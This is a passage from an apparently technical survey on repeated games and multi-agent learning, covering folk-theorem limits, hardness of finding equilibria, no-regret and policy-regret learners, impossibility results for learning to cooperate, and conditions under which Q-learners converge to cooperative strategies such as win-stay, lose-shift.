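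Uncertainty about what the partner did causes a different kind of loss. Suppose the players see only a shared signal, not each other's moves or their own payoffs. The signal is bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one of them defects. After a bad signal, both players switch to permanent defection with probability x, decided by a shared coin toss. Let L be the present value of what each player would lose if cooperation ended.

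A player who defects gains 1 but raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.4x. The threat of a breakdown deters defection only if the expected loss, 0.4xL, is at least 1. But bad signals also occur when both players cooperate. Each player loses an average of 0.1xL per round to these false alarms, which must then be at least 1/4. The average payoff therefore cannot exceed 1.75, however patient the players are. More patient players can lower x, but L grows with their patience, and the average loss from false alarms stays the same.

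Fudenberg and Maskin cite a general result by Radner, Myerson and Maskin that when players can't observe each other's moves directly and outcomes depend partly on chance, the equilibrium payoffs of very patient players may not approach those of players who don't discount the future.

### Finding an equilibrium

Even where cooperative equilibria exist, someone still has to find one. For two players who care about their average payoff, *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns the folk theorem into an algorithm. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the game, and the strategies it produces are compact enough to write down. It runs this fast partly because finding the harshest punishment in a two-player game amounts to solving a zero-sum game, for which efficient methods exist.

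With three players, it is much harder to work out how low the others can push one player's payoff. Two players who want to keep a third player's payoff low may have to randomize in just the right way. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding this lowest payoff is NP-hard, using a game in which the answer reveals whether three colours are enough to colour a network without giving two neighbours the same colour.

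An equilibrium doesn't have to use the harshest punishment, so this result alone leaves open the possibility that some other equilibrium is easier to find. Borgs and colleagues used a second construction to show that finding any equilibrium is hard. They take any one-shot two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer, who picks one of the other two and suggests a different move. That player pays the kibitzer the difference if the suggested move would have been better, and the kibitzer pays the difference if it would have been worse. The kibitzer can profit unless the other two are already playing an equilibrium of the original game. Any equilibrium of the repeated three-player game therefore yields an equilibrium of the one-shot two-player game, and nobody knows an efficient way to find equilibria of two-player games in general. Finding approximate equilibria is just as hard. It also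 follows that, unless finding equilibria of two-player games turns out to be easy, no efficient general-purpose learning method for games with three or more players is always a best reply to others who use it.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute what follows from it. They argue that if the difficulty of finding an equilibrium matters because real players have limited computing power, the same limit should apply to players who deviate. They also let players remember earlier computations. In their scheme, when one player departs from the agreed pattern, the others use their moves to exchange a secret by public-key encryption, then use it to coordinate a random-looking punishment that the deviator can't predict. Under these assumptions, an efficient algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium.

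This dispute matters little for the standard dilemmas. In a public goods game with a hundred players, universal defection is an obvious one-shot equilibrium, so Friedman's threat requires no further calculation. The hardness result matters more in large, irregular games, where nobody can identify a punishment just by looking at the game.

### Drift in populations

A population that has reached a cooperative equilibrium may not stay there. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed that no strategy without randomization is evolutionarily stable in this game. Robert Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat were.

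For instance, unconditional cooperators can drift into a tit-for-tat population and make it possible for always-defect to invade, as described earlier. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that every equilibrium is vulnerable to a similar indirect invasion when δ is high enough.

Always-defect is vulnerable too. García and van Veelen describe a route out of it that begins with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among defectors it also earns 0, so its share can drift upwards. This creates an opening for a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies after that. With δ = 0.9 in the donation game, the mutant loses 1.9 against always-defect but gains 17 against suspicious tit-for-tat, which responds to the first cooperative move and keeps cooperating. The mutant does better than the residents once suspicious tit-for-tat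 makes up about a tenth of the population. In the other direction, unconditional cooperators had to reach about 63% before always-defect could invade tit-for-tat. Defection is therefore easier to leave than tit-for-tat by these routes, though other mutants may offer shorter ones.

García and van Veelen placed no limit on how complicated strategies could become in their simulations. Populations of 512 and 1,024 kept swinging between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations occur than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

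Occasional mistakes can restore stability. If any move may be a mistake, every history eventually occurs, and players who differ only in how they respond to defection no longer earn the same payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition because it is not even subgame perfect. With δ above 1/2, win-stay, lose-shift meets it in the donation game, but so do grim trigger and always-defect. Mistakes can therefore make a strategy stable without determining whether players cooperate or defect.

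If using a complicated strategy slightly reduces a player's payoff, always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, according to Garcia in *In and out of Equilibrium II*. Where everyone cooperates, players who give up the ability to punish avoid this reduction and lose nothing, at least until defectors arrive.

### What the theorem is for

Defenders of the folk theorem can reply that they never offered it as a prediction. Aumann separates working out which cooperative outcomes are possible from choosing among them. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* makes a similar case for the reciprocity principle, its name for the finding that players can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's past behaviour. The principle establishes that cooperation is feasible and that the remaining problem is selection, but it can't predict what people will do.

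This is a fair defence, and the theorem is useful to a designer when it shows that cooperation is not an equilibrium. If δ is 0.3 in the donation game, steady cooperation between selfish players is not an equilibrium, and improving their learning algorithm will not change that. Raising b from 3 to 3.4 would make it an equilibrium, and so would making the interaction last a little longer. If δ is 0.9, the incentives already allow cooperation, and whether the players reach it depends on how they learn.

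## Why can no learning rule be guaranteed to cooperate with every partner?

Researchers who study online learning usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned with hindsight. The standard version, *external regret*, is the most the learner could have earned by repeating a single move in every round against the moves the partner actually made, minus what the learner did earn. A learner has "no regret" if this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round tends to 0. Several simple algorithms achieve this against any partner. In the donation game, however, having no regret rules out cooperation, even though it sounds like a sensible minimum requirement.

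### A short proof

If the partner's moves are held fixed, defecting would have raised the learner's payoff by c in each round in which it cooperated. In the other rounds it defected anyway, so if it cooperated in K rounds, its external regret is exactly cK. If regret per round tends to 0, so does the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates.

Cooperation need not decline quickly. Exp3 is a standard algorithm for learners that observe only their own payoffs. Its expected regret after 10,000 rounds of the donation game is at most about 1,250, by the bound used in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012). It therefore cooperates in at most about 12.5% of those rounds on average. Over a million rounds, the maximum is about 1.2%.

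Two such learners end up earning almost nothing. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each per round, but their external regret grows by 1 per round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a similar game.

### Counting the partner's reactions

External regret is misleading here because a tit-for-tat partner would not have kept cooperating with a defector. *Policy regret* corrects for this. It compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed move would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the partner had reacted. Against tit-for-tat over T rounds, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

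| Learner | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2T | T | 0 |
| Always-defect | 3 | 0 | 2T − 3 |

No learner can do well on both measures against this partner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same conflict can arise with other partners who react to recent moves.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari found a simple way to turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. The learner plays each chosen move for a block of τ rounds and gives the algorithm only the block's average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, a cooperative block that follows a defecting one earns −1 in its first round and 2 in each later round, an average of 2 − 3/τ, while another defecting block would earn 0. After a cooperative block, cooperating again earns an average of 2, while defecting earns 3/τ. In both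 cases, the advantage of cooperating is 2 − 3/τ. With single rounds this is −1, the usual cost of cooperating, but with blocks of two rounds it is +0.5. The short proof then applies in reverse and shows that the learner defects in a vanishing share of blocks.

The method works against any partner who remembers fewer rounds than a block contains. *Policy regret* also extends to sequential games. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the partner reacts to the learner's last few policies, so a learner who keeps one policy for long enough sees the partner's settled response.

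However, low policy regret does not imply cooperation. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that if two learners both have low external regret and respond only slightly to the last few moves, as many common algorithms do, then both also have low policy regret. If one learner changes its moves for a few rounds, the other hardly reacts, so counting that reaction barely changes the regret. In the donation game, these learners end up defecting, with low regret by both measures.

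Fixed moves are also a weak standard of comparison, because the best reply to a partner may be a conditional strategy. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that respond to past moves and may change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have no regret by this measure. But Liu and colleagues proved that no learner can keep this regret low in general unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both it and the partner have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to one round is not enough, because a player can use its own moves to record earlier events.

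One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms requires partners' memories to fade exponentially. With two players, this condition means that nothing in the history can lower the partner's chance of cooperating by more than an eighth of its value. If such a partner reacts only to the learner's last move, cooperating lowers the learner's current payoff by 1 and raises its next payoff by at most 3/8, so the learner does better by defecting. Tit-for-tat violates the condition because its chance of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. Another algorithm permits sharper reactions, including those of a tit-for-tat player who sometimes errs, but requires partners to change their strategies slowly. In simulated stag hunts, the first algorithm helped players reach the better equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether such an effect can be proved.

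A simple example shows why a guarantee requires partners to forget some of the past. One partner cooperates forever if the learner's first move is to cooperate, and otherwise defects forever. A second partner does the opposite. If the learner opens by cooperating with probability p, it earns at most 3(1 − p) per round against the second partner, while always-defect would have earned 3. The learner's loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless p = 0. But if p = 0, the learner earns at most 0 per round against the first partner, while always-cooperate would have earned 2. Arora, Dekel and Tewari used a partner of this kind to prove that no algorithm has low policy regret against every partner.

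### Partners who always forgive

These partners never forgive a wrong first move, and it seems unreasonable to expect a learner to cope with that. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proved that no learning rule can be guaranteed to cooperate with every partner even if all the partners are required to be forgiving.

In their setting, Alice and Bob repeat a game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Bob is *adaptive*, meaning that his moves may depend on everything that has happened in the game so far. She also has a finite list of simple strategies, called *experts*, such as playing the same move in every round. Her *adaptive regret* is the long-run average payoff that the best expert would have earned against Bob from the start, minus her own. She has learned to cooperate with Bob if this regret is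 not positive.

Earlier algorithms could achieve this if Bob was *flexible*, which roughly means that some fixed number of rounds is always enough to estimate how well an expert does against him, whatever Alice did before. Many ordinary learners are not flexible. In fictitious play, for instance, Bob plays the best reply to the frequencies of Alice's past moves. If she has played one move 1,000 times, she may have to play another about 1,000 times before he changes his reply.

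Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require only that Bob be *open-ended*, meaning that if Alice permanently commits to an expert, her long-run average payoff does not depend on what happened before. Bob then eventually forgives every mistake, but he may take arbitrarily long to do so.

Their theorem uses a coordination game in which Alice gets 1 if she and Bob choose the same one of N moves, and 0 otherwise. For any N of at least 3 and any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended Bob against whom Alice's adaptive regret is at least

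$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\varepsilon\right)^2$$

where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 for three moves and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows.

The proof constructs Bob from Alice's algorithm:

1. Let s be the chance that Alice never settles on one move if Bob plays at random forever.
2. If s is small, there is a round by which Alice has very probably settled. Bob plays at random until then. Afterwards he still plays at random, except that he matches one particular move whenever Alice has just played it. He picks the move she is least likely to have settled on. Alice then usually earns 1/N per round, although that move would have earned her 1.
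3. If s is large, Bob predicts how long Alice will stay with each move she tries. He plays at random for that long and starts matching her only afterwards. Any move would earn 1 in the long run if she kept to it, but she almost always gives up too early. Bob makes his predictions safer each time, so that the chance of ever being wrong stays below ε.
4. Ignoring ε, Alice's regret is at least (N − 2)/N − s against the first kind of Bob and s(N − 1)/N against the second. No value of s makes both small. With ten moves, the best compromise is s ≈ 0.42, which still leaves a regret of at least 0.38 against one of them.

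This game contains no temptation to exploit anyone, so the failure does not depend on a conflict of interest. The second construction also works in the donation game. Suppose Alice's long-run average loss to a partner who always defects is 0. Every run of cooperation she begins against such a partner must then end, because she would lose 1 per round if she cooperated forever. For each run, Bob can find a length that she will almost certainly not exceed. He defects until she exceeds it, then cooperates for as long as the run lasts.

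Alice will probably never see Bob cooperate, so she earns almost nothing. She would have averaged 2 per round in the long run by always cooperating, and she still would if she switched to that later. But a learner that keeps cooperating long enough to win over every partner like Bob must also, with some probability, lose 1 per round to a partner who never starts cooperating. So in the donation game, no learner can both fully protect itself against defectors and guarantee cooperation with every forgiving partner.

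One can fairly object that nobody is likely to meet this Bob. He knows Alice's algorithm and uses that knowledge to stay just beyond her patience. If an algorithm sometimes settles and sometimes keeps exploring, he may even need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm can succeed against every computable, open-ended partner. (In the donation-game version, Bob can find the lengths he needs by simulating Alice, provided that her algorithm is computable.)

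Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts for a reason. He might choose the simplest strategy that is a best reply to his beliefs about Alice, avoiding elaborate reactions that gain him nothing. Or he might belong to a hierarchy in which level-0 players have fixed strategies and higher-level players choose best replies to those on lower levels. Limiting Bob's level would still let him learn, while excluding strategies that make no sense against any opponent. They did not give an algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption.

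### Learning rules and Nash equilibrium

Two other impossibility theorems concern a different goal. In these, the designer chooses everyone's learning rule and wants the players to reach a Nash equilibrium in whatever game they face.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies *uncoupled* rules, under which a player can respond to everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not to other players' payoff functions. It proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

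One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a circle, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, everyone randomizes evenly. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a point where player 1 chooses its first move 51% of the time and the others still randomize evenly. Player 1 must stay at 51% there, and because it cannot detect the change in player 3's payoffs, it must also stay at 51% at the same point in the original game, instead of moving back towards 50%. The same holds for the other two players. The diagonal entries of the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium are therefore all 0, so its eigenvalues add up to 0. Their definition of convergence requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if the eigenvalues add up to 0.

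Uncoupled rules can still reach equilibrium in particular kinds of games. Many do so in the single-round donation game, but the equilibrium there is mutual defection. Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, whenever the game has one.

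Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, placed no restriction on what players know about each other's payoffs. They considered deterministic, continuous rules that leave players where they are at every equilibrium. Such a rule converges in their sense only if some quantity falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant across each connected set of equilibria. They gave a two-player game, with three moves each, in which no such rule converges. Its equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed steadily onto the loop, one could continuously shrink the whole space of strategies to a thin band around it, which is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle and the space does not.

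Most games have isolated equilibria, and in these games a rule that chooses one equilibrium and heads straight for it will converge. The difficulty is finding that equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this rule reaches an equilibrium even in the game with the loop, under a weaker kind of convergence. They conjecture that no rule can both reach equilibrium in every game and be easy to compute at each step, unless finding equilibria is itself easy. The 2023 theorem does not cover random rules either. Players can jump to random strategies until they land near an equilibrium, which eventually works but can take exponentially long.

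These theorems matter less for cooperation than the regret argument and Loftin and Oliehoek's result, because a rule that always reached some equilibrium of the repeated donation game could still end in permanent defection.

### Prescribing the rule to everyone

Much more is possible if the designer can choose every player's rule and aims for cooperation instead of equilibrium, as in the theorem on aspirations by Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) described earlier. There, a dissatisfied player's chance of switching depends on how far its payoff fell short of its aspiration, and small random disturbances occasionally shift the aspirations.

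Without the disturbances, players who have come to expect 0 would stay satisfied with mutual defection. Suppose a disturbance raises one player's aspiration above 0. That player may try cooperating, which earns it −1 but gives the partner 3 and so raises the partner's aspiration a little. Once the first player returns to defecting, both are dissatisfied with 0, and they may happen to cooperate at the same time. Each then gets 2 and is content to continue. If a disturbance later interrupts cooperation, both players still aspire to nearly 2, so they keep switching until they cooperate again, provided their aspirations adjust slowly enough to stay high during the search.

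Marden, Young and Pao extended this idea to larger groups in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (2014). Each player is either content or discontent. Content players repeat their last move except for rare experiments, while discontent players choose at random. A player usually becomes discontent when its payoff changes. It becomes content again with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number, so higher payoffs make this more likely.

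Suppose we rescale the donation game so that mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. Two discontent players both become content with probability ε^0.8 if they happen to cooperate and ε^1.6 if they happen to defect. With ε = 0.01, they are about 40 times as likely to become content after cooperating. As ε approaches 0, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that no group of players is unaffected by what the others do. Each player needs to observe only their own moves and payoffs.

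Both results avoid the impossibility theorems by specifying how the partner behaves. The players cooperate most of the time, so they do not have low external regret. It is therefore unclear whether a selfish player would follow the rule.

Let δ = 0.9, and suppose an aspiration player expects about 2 per round and, when dissatisfied, changes its move with probability 1/20 each round. A partner who always cooperates earns 20 in total. A partner who always defects earns 3 per round until the player reacts, which takes 20 rounds on average. The defector's expected total is about 23. Slow reactions help the players search for cooperation but also make exploitation profitable for an impatient partner.

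Players do not always gain by abandoning a cooperative learning rule. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports that, in simulations of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. Most pairs cooperated if just one player instead used a rule that raises the joint payoff when the two players earn similar amounts and otherwise reduces the gap between them. When players could also change their learning rules, selfish learning lost out if these rules changed much more slowly than strategies, but won if both changed at a similar pace.

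In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (2004), Brafman and Tennenholtz directly addressed the incentive to deviate by requiring the learning algorithms themselves to form an equilibrium. No player may gain much by switching to another algorithm, and players who follow the algorithms must earn a good payoff within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, even if they did not know the game at the start. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such algorithms exist for two-player repeated games if both players can observe each other's moves and payoffs. Without those observations, such algorithms do not always exist.

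In the donation game, two players could try all four pairs of moves in an agreed order to learn the payoffs, then cooperate. If either departs from the plan, the other defects from then on. This is grim trigger with an initial learning phase. It makes deviation unprofitable for players who are patient enough, and it limits what a player can lose to a persistent defector.

But the players must agree on the plan beforehand. Suppose the plan calls for both to cooperate in round 1 and for only the second player to defect in round 2. If the second player uses tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in round 2 because it copies the first player's move from round 1. The first player will treat this as a deviation and defect forever, even though each player would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

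## When do two reinforcement learners provably end up cooperating?

Developers train most software agents with a standard method such as Q-learning, which is designed only to increase the agent's own reward. In simulations, such agents sometimes cooperate without an agreed plan, and economists worry that pricing programs could do the same at customers' expense. Recent theorems partly explain this behaviour by showing which forms of cooperation these learners can sustain and, for some starting points, how they reach them.

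### The route out of defection

The most detailed result is the convergence theorem by Bertrand and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covers two Q-learners that remember only the last round and share a single Q-table. Each player looks up that round from its own perspective and usually takes the move with the higher estimated value. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry for player 1's state and move.

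A strategy is a *fixed point* if the move it prescribes has the higher estimated payoff in every state when both players follow it and the table contains the true long-run payoffs. Only three symmetric strategies can be fixed points: always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Always-defect is a fixed point for every γ. Win-stay, lose-shift is one when exploration is rare and γ exceeds its patience threshold from repeated play, which is 1/2 in the running example.

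The route from defection to cooperation passes through another strategy, *lose-shift*, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose γ = 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, nobody explores, and the table starts with these estimates:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 5 | 8 |
| Both cooperated | 12 | 15 |

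Defecting has the higher estimate in both rows, so the players start as always-defect players. They then go through three phases:

1. Both defect and earn 0. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection shrinks by 1% per round and drops below 5 after 47 rounds.
2. Both now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 15 towards 9.5, its true value while they alternate. Ten rounds later it is below 12.
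3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes them win-stay, lose-shift players. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs from 12 towards 20, and they never change again.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic, but not too optimistic. If the estimate of 12 had been 9, the players would have alternated forever and averaged 1 per round. If it had been above 20, mutual cooperation would have yielded less than they expected, and they could have gone back to defecting. The length of each phase in rounds is roughly proportional to 1/α.

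This calculation does not use the temptation payoff of 3 or the sucker's payoff of −1. Two players who share a table and never explore always make the same move, so neither finds out what exploiting a cooperator would earn. The same argument would work at γ = 0.3, where steady cooperation is not an equilibrium. (Bertrand and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point.) Convergence to cooperation therefore does not by itself establish that cooperating is in these learners' interest.

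### Adding exploration

Players who explore independently sometimes exploit each other. For this case, Bertrand and colleagues prove that if α and the exploration rate are small enough, the players very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift, again in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. They count both outcomes as cooperative, but two lose-shift players earn only half as much as two steady cooperators. Lose-shift is also not a fixed point. In the example, if the partner will cooperate after mutual defection, defecting is worth about 11.5 and cooperating about 10.5.

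The proof shows that a small number of exploratory moves cannot reverse the order of two estimates that are far enough apart, because each move shifts an estimate by a limited amount. Its bound on the number of such moves is very loose. For the starting estimates above, it would require an exploration rate far below one in a billion. In simulations, though, players who took the lower-rated move 1% of the time followed almost the same path as players who never explored.

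These simulations used a mild dilemma. Their payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 9, in which win-stay, lose-shift requires a γ of at least 0.125, and the simulations set γ to 0.6. Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of step size and exploration rate 100 times. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and no run ended in cooperation when players took the lower-rated move 20% of the time.

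They also replaced the table with a small neural network. They could not set the network's starting estimates directly, so they first trained it against a partner who moved at random. The network then played against itself while exploration declined from 50% to 1%. In the five runs they report, it went from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 updates. Unlike the learner in the theorem, it first learned to cooperate after being exploited and unlearned this only at the end.

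Training against a random partner would also work for the table in the running example. Such a partner cooperates half the time, so every estimate for defecting becomes 15 and every estimate for cooperating becomes 14. The theorem does not cover these values, because it requires the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to be below about 9.5. But working through the updates without exploration shows that the players still reach win-stay, lose-shift after 21 rounds.

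### Separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. Without exploration, two separate tables with identical starting values would give the same result as a shared one, because both players would have identical experiences. If the starting values differ, the players can choose different actions. Suppose player 2's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts at 4 instead of 5. After 47 rounds, player 1 cooperates alone and gets −1, while player 2 gets 3. If both players' estimates for the states that follow are around 5, player 1's estimate for cooperating falls to about 4.9 and player 2's estimate for defecting rises to about 5.2, which gives both a stronger reason to defect.

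The theorem also gives no protection against a partner who does not learn. A Q-learner facing a persistent defector will eventually learn to defect, but the optimism that helps it find cooperation also keeps it trying to cooperate in the meantime. Bertrand and colleagues prove convergence but do not bound the losses from these attempts.

### A test for stability

Separate learners are easier to analyse once they are close to cooperating. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give a general test for whether such learners will stay there. Take a *profile*, which prescribes one move to each agent for everything it might observe. For each observation and move, calculate what an agent would earn by making that move once and then following the profile, while everyone else follows it too:

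$$Q_g(o,a) = R_g(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T_g(o,a,o')\,Q_g\big(o', g(o')\big)$$

These are the Bellman equations of the profile, where g(o) is the prescribed move after observation o, R_g is the expected immediate payoff, and T_g is the probability of observing o′ next. The profile is stable under Q-learning if the prescribed move is strictly best after every observation. Learners cannot settle on the profile if another move is strictly better after some observation.

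The proof works because small errors in the estimates do not change which move is best. Near the equilibrium, each agent's partners keep behaving the same way even though their estimates are still changing, so each agent faces a fixed environment, the condition required for the single-agent convergence proof. Geng and colleagues prove that the same test works for actor-critic learning, a method that stores a policy separately from its estimates of how good each move is.

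For win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 20. Defecting earns 3 now and 0 in the next round before cooperation resumes, for a total of 3 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.8, which is the smallest margin between the prescribed move and the alternative in any state. Learners return to the equilibrium if every estimate starts within half that margin, or 0.4, of its true value. That is a very small range for estimates around 20, though the full basin of attraction may be much larger.

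The table applies the test to the donation game when exploration is rare.

| Strategy used by both players | Stable if | Smallest margin at b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | always | 1 |
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | – |
| Always-cooperate | never | – |

The conditions for grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are the patience thresholds from repeated-game theory. Learning therefore makes neither strategy harder to sustain than it is for fully rational players, at least when exploration is rare.

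Tit-for-tat fails because a player doesn't learn to copy a tit-for-tat partner. The partner's next move depends only on the player's current move, so if cooperating gives a higher return after one history, it does so after all of them. At γ = 0.9, retaliating gives a lower return than forgiving, as described earlier, so the player learns to cooperate unconditionally. If γ is below c/b, it learns to defect unconditionally.

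This conclusion depends on what the agents learn. A Q-learner chooses a separate move for each state. Wolfe and Plotkin instead study agents that adjust two probabilities, that of cooperating after a partner cooperates and that of cooperating after it defects. They prove that some populations of such agents move towards tit-for-tat under restricted dynamics.

Exploration can also make grim trigger unstable if players are very patient. Two grim-trigger players stuck in mutual defection return to cooperation only if both cooperate by accident at the same time. If the partner explores often enough, a patient player does better by cooperating deliberately and waiting for the partner to do so by chance. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this makes grim trigger unstable when players move at random between about 2% and 31% of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable at γ = 0.9 if players move at random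 less than about 20% of the time.

These exact conditions cast doubt on one of Bertrand and colleagues' explanations. They say their players didn't cooperate at the highest exploration rate because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable. But under Geng and colleagues' formula, the strategy needs a γ of only about 0.38 to be stable at that rate, and Bertrand and colleagues used 0.6. The players probably failed to find or keep an equilibrium that still existed.

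A profile that passes the test is guaranteed to exist and to be stable. But always-defect also passes, so the test does not determine whether the learners will reach that profile or always-defect.

### Partners who meet only once

Geng and colleagues also apply their test to changing environments, larger groups, and populations in which players rarely meet the same partner twice. There, reputation can replace repeated meetings. Suppose cooperating gives a player a good reputation and defecting gives it a bad one. Each player sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Players cooperate with partners they consider good and defect against the rest.

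A player who defects against a good partner saves c. In the next encounter, the new partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. Cooperating is therefore better if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, partners must see reputations at least 37% of the time (q ≥ 0.37). A lower q requires more patience (a higher γ), and if q is below 1/3, no amount of patience is enough.

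Geng and colleagues restrict their result to agents that must defect against partners they know to be bad, so the agents learn only how to treat good ones. If the agents could choose freely, they would face the same problem as tit-for-tat players. Defecting against a bad partner damages a player's own reputation, so whenever the inequality holds, the player does better by cooperating with bad partners too.

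More detailed rules for assigning reputations avoid this problem by treating defection against a bad partner as justified. Eight such combinations of rule and strategy are called the "leading eight". Geng and colleagues show that all eight are stable if γ > c/b and players always see each other's reputations. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight strategies.

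### Cooperation without an incentive

Q-learners can also appear to cooperate in the single-round donation game, where defecting always pays 1 more. Geng and colleagues analyse two learners who have no memory and start with identical estimates. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium that passes their test. But if the players move at random with a probability below

$$1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

which is about 42% at b = 3 and c = 1, the learners can also settle at a point where cooperating and defecting have equal estimates. Geng and colleagues call this a *pseudo-equilibrium*.

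The players alternate between cooperation and defection because each updates the estimate for the move it uses most far more often than the estimate for the other. While both cooperate, they try defecting only occasionally. Those trials bring high rewards and eventually raise the estimate for defecting above the estimate for cooperating. Both players then switch to defection and receive almost no reward. They now update the estimate for defecting in nearly every round, so it falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating hardly changes. Soon cooperating has the higher estimate again, and both switch back.

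If players move at random 10% of the time, cooperating has the higher estimate about 97% of the time at this point, and each player cooperates in about 92% of rounds. As random moves become rarer, the cooperation rate approaches 100%. As they become more common, players update both estimates at similar rates, and above the 42% threshold only mutual defection remains.

When exploration is very rare, almost any optimistic start leads to the pseudo-equilibrium. Even if the estimate for defecting starts higher, the estimate for cooperating only needs to be above 0, the value of continued mutual defection. The learners converge to the pseudo-equilibrium even though the game has no cooperative equilibrium, and a player who noticed this could earn more by defecting in every round.

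The win-stay, lose-shift players in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem begin similarly, with an optimistic estimate for cooperating that stays high for longer than the estimate for defecting. With one round of memory and γ above 1/2, however, their cooperation survives even if they learn the true payoff of every move, because a player who defects loses more in the next round than it gained. One can therefore check whether agents are really sustaining cooperation by making a single agent defect and seeing whether its long-run payoff falls.

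### How noise moves learners between equilibria

The stability test describes how estimates change on average. Real learners update from limited samples, and chance can push them out of one equilibrium's basin of attraction and into another's. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, isolated this effect in two learners with separate tables and one round of memory. The learners used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the average value of the learner's moves there, weighted by how often it makes them, instead of by the value of its best move.

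Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by making each update equal its exact average. The learners then reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40–50% of 250 random starting points, and only if the step size and exploration rate were both below about 0.1. When learners instead jumped straight to their best replies, at most one starting point in 64 led to win-stay, lose-shift.

They then restored the noise by having each learner update from a batch of observed rounds. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share of 1,000 runs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%, so noise roughly doubled the rate of cooperation. The rise took on the order of 100,000 rounds, while learners that updated after every round, under somewhat different settings, needed about a million.

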